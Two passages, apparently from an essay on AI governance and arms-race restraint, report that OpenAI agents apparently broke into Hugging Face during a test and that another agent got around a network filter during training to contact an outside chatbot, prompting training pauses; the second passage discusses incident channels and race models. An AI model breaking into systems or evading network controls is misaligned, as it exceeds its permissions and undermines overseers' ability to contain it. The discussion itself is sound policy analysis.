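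AI companies have gone further, but only after things went wrong. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. It then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools. It accepted a delay despite strong competition, which counts against the idea that a competitor never stops. But these decisions were temporary, and OpenAI could see its own system misbehaving. A general would find it much harder to pause automated defenses that misbehaved during a war.

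The incident channel could matter more than its modest purpose suggests, because each state's restraint in the pause example above depends on noticing quickly when the other starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh's result also favors openness. But if governments commit in advance and can't change course, each side would take more risks after learning how close its rival is, according to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Governments can usually change course on a factory or a supply convoy, so openness seems more likely to help there than in a short race to build a decisive weapon.
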